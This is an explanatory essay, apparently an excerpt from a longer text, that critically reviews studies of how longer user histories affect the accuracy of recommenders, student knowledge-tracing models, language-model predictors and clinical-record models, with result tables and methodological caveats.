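*BERT4Rec* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2019) is a well-known early example of a recommender built on a transformer. In training, the model predicts randomly hidden items in each customer's history from the items before and after them. To make a recommendation, it predicts a hidden item added to the end of the history.

The researchers tried five maximum history lengths on Amazon reviews of beauty products. For each of 40,226 customers, the model ranked the item the customer reviewed next against 100 others. The hit rate is the share of customers for whom the right item ranked in the top 10. NDCG also gives more credit for a higher rank.

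| Maximum length (Beauty) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.3006 | 0.3061 | 0.3057 | 0.3054 | 0.3047 |
| NDCG | 0.1826 | 0.1875 | 0.1837 | 0.1833 | 0.1832 |
| Training speed (sequences per second) | 5,504 | 3,256 | 2,284 | 1,776 | 1,441 |

On MovieLens-1M, a set of film ratings, an input limit of 200 items worked best among those tested, which ranged from 10 to 400. The paper's explanation is that a longer input adds both information and noise.

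The experiment can't establish this. Beauty customers have 8.8 items on average and at least five each, so at most about a quarter can have more than 20. For everyone else, limits of 20 and 50 supply the same history. The hit rate fell by 0.14 percentage points between those limits, or about 56 customers, while the standard error of each hit rate is about 0.23 points. NDCG fell by 2.3%, which is harder to dismiss as chance, but the paper reports only one result per length and not how much results vary between training runs.

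If the small decline is real, noise in old purchases may have caused it. The extra empty positions could also have affected training, or there may have been too few customers with long histories for the model to learn what old purchases mean. One could test for noise by scoring only customers with more than 50 purchases and replacing their older purchases with another customer's, and test for a shortage of data by varying the number of customers.

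The MovieLens result is also harder to interpret because a longer limit changes how much the model learns from each user as well as how much history it can use. On that dataset, the program hides 20% of the items, which gives 2 training targets in a 10-item history and 40 in a 200-item one. Sun and colleagues also observe that accuracy stays very stable as the limit grows, which is the safer conclusion for Beauty.

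### The same clicks in windows of 40 and 1,000

In a later experiment, reported in *Rethinking Lifelong Sequential Recommendation with Incremental Multi-Interest Attention*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2021) trained five existing recommenders with windows of 40 and 1,000 items, using the same underlying records for both. For the short window, they cut longer records into separate stretches of 40, so the older clicks stayed in the training data. The table gives the percentage hit rates in the top 10, again against 100 wrong options.

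| Recommender | MovieLens-1M, 40 → 1,000 | MovieLens-25M, 40 → 1,000 | XLong, 40 → 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 77.7 → 80.4 | 97.1 → 97.6 | 46.6 → 80.8 |
| GRU4Rec | 38.1 → 37.7 | 90.5 → 89.7 | 16.0 → 16.7 |
| MIND | 69.1 → 70.0 | 93.3 → 93.3 | 26.1 → 23.5 |
| ComiRec-SA | 55.3 → 57.7 | 89.9 → 90.5 | 49.0 → 37.1 |
| ComiRec-DR | 57.6 → 55.3 | 93.0 → 89.6 | 59.2 → 28.4 |

SASRec is an attention model much like BERT4Rec, but it processes the history only from left to right. GRU4Rec is a recurrent model. MIND and the two ComiRec models condense the history into a few vectors, each meant to represent one of the user's interests.

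The differences are greatest on XLong, a set of clicks from Alibaba's advertising platform, where users average about 800 actions. Users in the two film datasets average about 160, so a window of 1,000 is mostly empty. On XLong, SASRec's hit rate rose by 34 points and ComiRec-DR's fell by 31. Wu and colleagues attribute the declines to noise, but SASRec gained from the same old clicks, so whether a click acts as noise depends on the model. GRU4Rec's flat results are consistent with old items fading from its state. For MIND and ComiRec, compressing 1,000 clicks into a few short vectors probably mixes up items that a window of 40 would have kept separate.

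The test may account for part of SASRec's gain. Wu and colleagues drew the wrong options at random from about 750,000 items, so a model can often identify the correct item by its resemblance to an earlier click. A history of 1,000 clicks offers many more chances of a resemblance than one of 40. The scoring also favours models with several interest vectors, since it first picks the vector that best matches the correct answer. This inflates their hit rates at both lengths, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows.

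### Why results from 2026 conflict

Three studies from 2026 appear to disagree about whether recommenders benefit from longer histories. *Efficient Sequential Recommendation for Long Term User Interest Via Personalization* is the most favourable to longer histories. In it, researchers at Meta tested two large recommenders, HSTU and HLLM. HSTU reads a sequence of item codes. HLLM uses one language model to turn each item's description into a vector and another to read the sequence of vectors. Both kept improving on data from Mercari, a marketplace for second-hand goods, as the history grew from 128 to 2,000 events.

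The table shows the percentage of predictions in their main comparison that had the right item in the top 10. On Mercari, the short histories hold 256 events and the full ones hold 1,280. On a Danish news site, the short histories hold 100 events and the full ones hold 500. In the last column, the model gets the recent events plus a compressed version of the older ones.

| Recommender and data | Recent events only | Full history | Recent events plus compressed older ones |
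|---|---|---|---|
| HSTU, Mercari | 45.6 | 51.4 | 51.6 |
| HLLM, Mercari | 47.5 | 49.9 | 49.8 |
| HSTU, news | 43.6 | 44.8 | 45.0 |
| HLLM, news | 38.1 | 50.1 | 48.0 |

By contrast, accuracy was lower with a longer history in a recommender for Forum, a new Facebook app for people who use its discussion groups. In *Exploring Forum Post Retrieval with Generative Modeling*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to read a user's past posts and generate a three-part code for the next post the user would like, share, save or comment on. After 200,000 training steps, the model's ten suggestions included the right code for 6.7% of users with a history of 10 items and 5.4% with a history of 50.

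In the third study, longer histories made little difference. In *Less is More*, Chauhan (2026) used four general language models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to predict what 50 customers would buy next, based on each customer's last 5 to 50 purchases of office products. The average score was 0.19 with 5 purchases and 0.18 with 50, although the longer prompts used eight times as many tokens.

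The difference probably comes from how many training predictions each model gets from a history. HSTU and HLLM learn to predict the next item at every position, so a history of 1,280 events gives them over a thousand training predictions. The forum recommender learns to predict only the single post at the end of each history. Lengthening its input from 10 items to 50 therefore makes its problem more complicated without adding training predictions or training steps. The use of language models does not explain the difference, because HLLM is built from two language models in the same Llama 3.2 family as the forum recommender.

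Li and colleagues also blame the fixed number of steps. Their second explanation is that a longer history puts the prediction further from the most recent posts, but their prompt lists posts in chronological order, so the latest ones stay next to the prediction however many older ones come before them.

The comparison is not controlled, because only people with at least 50 recorded actions could be in the long-history test. Another result suggests that accuracy depends on more than length. A model trained on histories of varying length, from 5 to 25 items, was right for only 4.9% of users, fewer than the models trained on either fixed length.

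Meta's comparison is biased towards long histories because the models with short histories trained only on each user's most recent events, while the others trained on all of them. The gain therefore includes the effect of extra training data, which by itself raised accuracy in the Netflix experiment described in the first section. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by cutting the record into stretches.

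The datasets also differ in how much an extra item can help. An "item" on Mercari is a combination of brand and category, such as Lego toys, and events include viewing and liking as well as buying. The models rank the right combination in their top 10, out of over a million, about half the time. This suggests that people often return to combinations they have looked at before, and a longer history is more likely to include the earlier visit. Someone's last 50 purchases of office products may be much less useful for predicting the next one.

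Chauhan's flat result is the weakest of the three. Scores varied between customers with a standard deviation of about 0.10, so with 50 customers, the difference between two history lengths has a margin of error of up to 0.04, or about a fifth of the average score. (The margin is smaller if the same customers score well at both lengths.) A relative gain of 13%, like HSTU's on Mercari, could therefore have gone unnoticed.

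The score is also crude. It counts the words that the predicted and actual product names share and adds a bonus for the right category, so a sensible prediction in different words may get little credit. None of the four models had trained on sequences of purchases. The result is a good reason to test long prompts before paying for them, but it is weak evidence about how much useful information the older purchases contain. In *Reasoning to Rank*, a language model trained for recommendation did improve as its history grew to 20 items.

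### How large services use thousands of past actions

Services with millions of users can't easily run a large model over each person's whole history every time a page loads. Lengthening the history from 256 events to 1,280 multiplies the comparisons in an attention layer by 25. Engineers have three main ways to deal with this.

The first is to search the history. To decide whether to show a particular tent, the system first picks out the user's past actions related to tents and gives only those to the model. A simple version selects actions from the same product category, and others learn which actions to select.

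Search also limits attention dilution. Suppose 40 of a user's 10,000 past actions concern camping, and each has an attention score 3 higher than the rest. With the whole history in the window, softmax gives those 40 actions about 7% of the attention weight in total. If a perfect search returns only those 40, they get all of it. But a search by category misses connections between categories. Someone who has just bought pregnancy vitamins may soon want a pram, and a search for past purchases of prams would not find the vitamins.

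Pi and colleagues (2020) reported in *Search-based User Interest Modeling with Lifelong Sequential Behavior Data* that searching histories of up to 54,000 actions raised the click-through rate of Alibaba's live display advertising by 7.1%. The system it replaced condensed histories into a fixed-size memory, so the gain combines the benefits of a longer history and a better way to use it.

Wu and colleagues point out that this kind of search needs a candidate item to compare with the history. It therefore suits the later stage of a recommender, which scores a short list of candidates. The earlier stage has no candidates yet, because it has to find that short list in the whole catalogue.

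Compressing the history avoids this limitation. Wu and colleagues' own model, LimaRec, uses linear attention, so it can add each new click to a fixed-size state and then discard the click. It outperformed two earlier memory-based designs on all four of their datasets. However, because its state is a running sum, stored items can interfere with each other, as described in the section on recurrent models.

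The Meta researchers compress only the older events. They place a few trainable tokens after the first 1,024 events and let the recent events attend to those tokens but not to the older events. As the table above shows, this preserved nearly all the benefit of the full history in three of the four tests, but HLLM on news lost 2 of the 12 points it had gained.

A single token did as well as many. HSTU's hit rate on Mercari was 52.0% with one token, 51.6% with four and 51.9% with 256. When the researchers looked for the old events that best matched the content of the tokens, they found mostly events related to the next item. For a user about to look at Lego toys, the closest matches were earlier Lego items. Much of the older history's value may therefore come from a few strong interests, though the researchers show only selected examples.

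A summary of old behaviour could also become less useful as it ages. To test this, the researchers kept the compressed version of the first 1,024 events and moved the window of recent events forward by up to 464 events. Accuracy fell just as much for the model with the full history, so there was no sign that the summary lost its value faster. The test measures age in events rather than months, and active users can generate 464 events quickly.

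The third approach is to let the model attend to the full history directly, as HSTU and HLLM do. At these lengths, running the models took less extra time than that factor of 25 suggests. On eight H100 processors, HSTU processed the evaluation data in 8.8 seconds with full histories and 8.6 with short ones. HLLM took 164 seconds with full histories and 124 with short ones, and compression reduced the longer time to 145. Full histories slowed training more. Each pass through the data took three to four times as long, and compression did not reduce that time. These are laboratory measurements, and a live service could save more time by storing the compressed history and reusing it for many recommendations.

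### Student answers

Knowledge tracing means predicting whether a student will get the next exercise right. The usual measure is AUC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be right than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

Most tracing models cap the input at a few hundred answers. In *No Length Left Behind*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023) raised the cap for existing models from 200 to 1,000 answers on two datasets from ASSISTments, an American maths practice website, and from 200 to 5,000 on the Algebra 2005 dataset. They tested the models on students with more than 200 answers. The higher caps improved predictions on the ASSISTments data, and two of the models matched or outperformed the paper's own model. Predictions on Algebra 2005 did not improve significantly.

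Zhang and colleagues suggest that records in Algebra 2005, which average 1,069 answers, are too long for the models to connect distant answers, and that accuracy was already high. The number of students may also matter. Algebra 2005 has 567, while the larger ASSISTments dataset has 28,325, so a model trained on Algebra 2005 has far fewer people from whom to learn how answers a thousand exercises apart are related. The old answers may also add almost nothing once the latest 200 are known. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

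Some of the gain on the ASSISTments data could come from having fewer breaks in the records. Zhang and colleagues cut long records into pieces of 200, so an answer near the start of a piece may have almost no history, like the first words of a text chunk in *Shortformer*. A higher cap removes most of these breaks. The same should be true on Algebra 2005, though, where raising the cap helped little.

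They also report that raising the cap on history length did not improve a recurrent knowledge-tracing model's predictions for students with fewer than 10 answers, which they attribute to overfitting. A simpler reason is that any cap above 10 already includes all of these students' answers, so raising it gives the model no new information about them.

Recurrent and attention-based tracers did not divide neatly when both had a cap of 200. The table gives their AUC for all students.

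| Tracer | ASSISTments 2009 | ASSISTments 2012 | Algebra 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DKT (recurrent, LSTM) | 0.745 | 0.736 | 0.809 |
| SAKT (plain attention) | 0.750 | 0.730 | 0.793 |
| AKT (attention with forgetting) | 0.765 | 0.779 | 0.821 |

SAKT, which uses plain attention, was slightly better than the LSTM on one dataset and worse on two, including the one with the longest records. AKT, which gives older answers less weight, was best on all three. This is consistent with the idea that students forget and that their latest answers are the best guide to what they know now, but AKT differs from SAKT in other ways that could also explain its better results. All the models had the same cap on history length, so these results don't show which kind would gain most from a longer history.

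Zhang and colleagues' own model combines attention over the last 200 answers with a count of all the student's right and wrong answers on each skill. Using the counts takes the same amount of computation however long the record is. On the long records in Algebra 2005, removing the attention part, together with a training task that depends on it, lowered AUC only from 0.836 to 0.831. For these students, the exact order of the answers evidently adds little to what the model can learn from the counts.

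Language models have done much worse at this task. In *Foundational ASSIST*, Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026) gave four open models the full text of students' earlier exercises and answers, without training them for the task. The best, GPT-OSS-120B, reached an AUC of 0.56. Llama-3.3-70B predicted success for nearly everyone and identified only 13% of failures. Performance stayed close to chance whether the models had 50 earlier answers or 400.

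This is partly due to how Worden and colleagues chose the exercises. To balance the test, they divided each record into blocks of ten and took the first right and the first wrong answer from each. This removes most of the benefit of knowing how good a student is. Suppose half the students get 90% of exercises right and the other half get 50%. A model that could tell only which group a student belonged to would have an AUC of 0.74 on ordinary data but about 0.55 on the balanced test, because most blocks supply one right and one wrong answer for strong and weak students alike.

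The AUCs of 0.73 to 0.82 for trained tracers are therefore not a fair comparison, and a history that perfectly revealed a student's general ability would hardly affect the results. The models could still have done better by predicting which exercises a particular student would find hard, but they mostly failed to do so.

The flat curve from 50 to 400 answers also compares different groups of students. Each prediction used the student's full history up to that point, so predictions based on 400 earlier answers are for later exercises and come only from students with long records.

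### Two predictions from the same trading records

A tally may be enough for one prediction about a person and useless for another. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *BehaviorBench* with 2,000 accounts on Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. Language models were asked to predict which outcome an account would finally back in a market, and how heavily its holdings would favour it. They also had to predict whether the account's next trade would be a purchase or a sale, and how large it would be.

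Accuracy in predicting the final position rose sharply with a modest amount of history. Further history helped less, and very long histories could make the model worse at predicting how heavily an account would commit. Accuracy in predicting the direction of the next trade kept rising until the model had the account's full visible history.

The best way to present the history also differed between the two tasks. The table shows GPT-5.4's percentage of correct predictions, along with a baseline that had no history.

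| Input | Final position | Buy or sell |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 53.1 | 52.9 |
| Recent trades, listed in order | 70.8 | 75.4 |
| Written profile of the account | 73.2 | 69.1 |

A likely reason is that final positions depend on stable habits. If an account backs "no" in 70% of markets, 25 past markets are enough to estimate that rate with a standard error of 9 percentage points, and 100 markets reduce the error to 5. A profile can state the habit in a sentence. The next trade depends more on what the account currently holds, since an account that has sold everything cannot sell more. A model can work out the current holding only by subtracting all earlier sales from all earlier purchases. If an old trade is missing, the result is wrong, and a general profile does not include the current holding.

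When Yang and colleagues replaced the profiles with random ones, the irrelevant history made predictions of the final position worse and led to very large errors in the predicted size of trades. These accounts don't necessarily correspond to individual people, because one person can control several and programs may run others.

### Health records

A medical record is a sequence of diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and visits that can run to tens of thousands of events. In *Context Clues*, Wornow and colleagues (2025) tested how much of this sequence a model should be given. They trained models of several designs with input windows of up to about 16,000 tokens and used them for 14 clinical predictions, such as whether a patient would return to hospital.

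As with the clicks on XLong, whether a longer window helped or hurt depended on the model's design. Mamba, a recurrent model, did best with its longest window and beat the previous best model on 9 of the 14 tasks. Hyena, which is based on long convolutions, got worse with long windows.

Wornow and colleagues also examined three features that set medical records apart from ordinary text, one of which is repetition. Doctors and billing systems often copy old diagnoses into each new visit, so a record may list diabetes 50 times. If 60% of the events are copies, a window of 500 events contains only 200 distinct ones. Some of the benefit of a longer window may therefore come from making up for the space that copies take.

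Events are also irregularly spaced in time. Five hundred events could cover a week in intensive care or ten years of routine appointments, so limiting the number of events is a poor way to control how far back a model's input goes.

The models did worse on patients with more repetitive or more irregular records, but models with longer windows were less affected. Serious chronic illness, rather than repetition itself, may be the cause, since people who have one get more visits, more copied diagnoses and outcomes that are probably harder to predict with a window of any length.

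The third feature is that patients' conditions tend to become more complicated with time. Unlike later words in ordinary text, later events in a medical record are therefore harder to predict, even though the model has more history by then. Someone who plotted loss against the amount of history could easily blame old records for a rise in loss caused by the patients' more complicated conditions.
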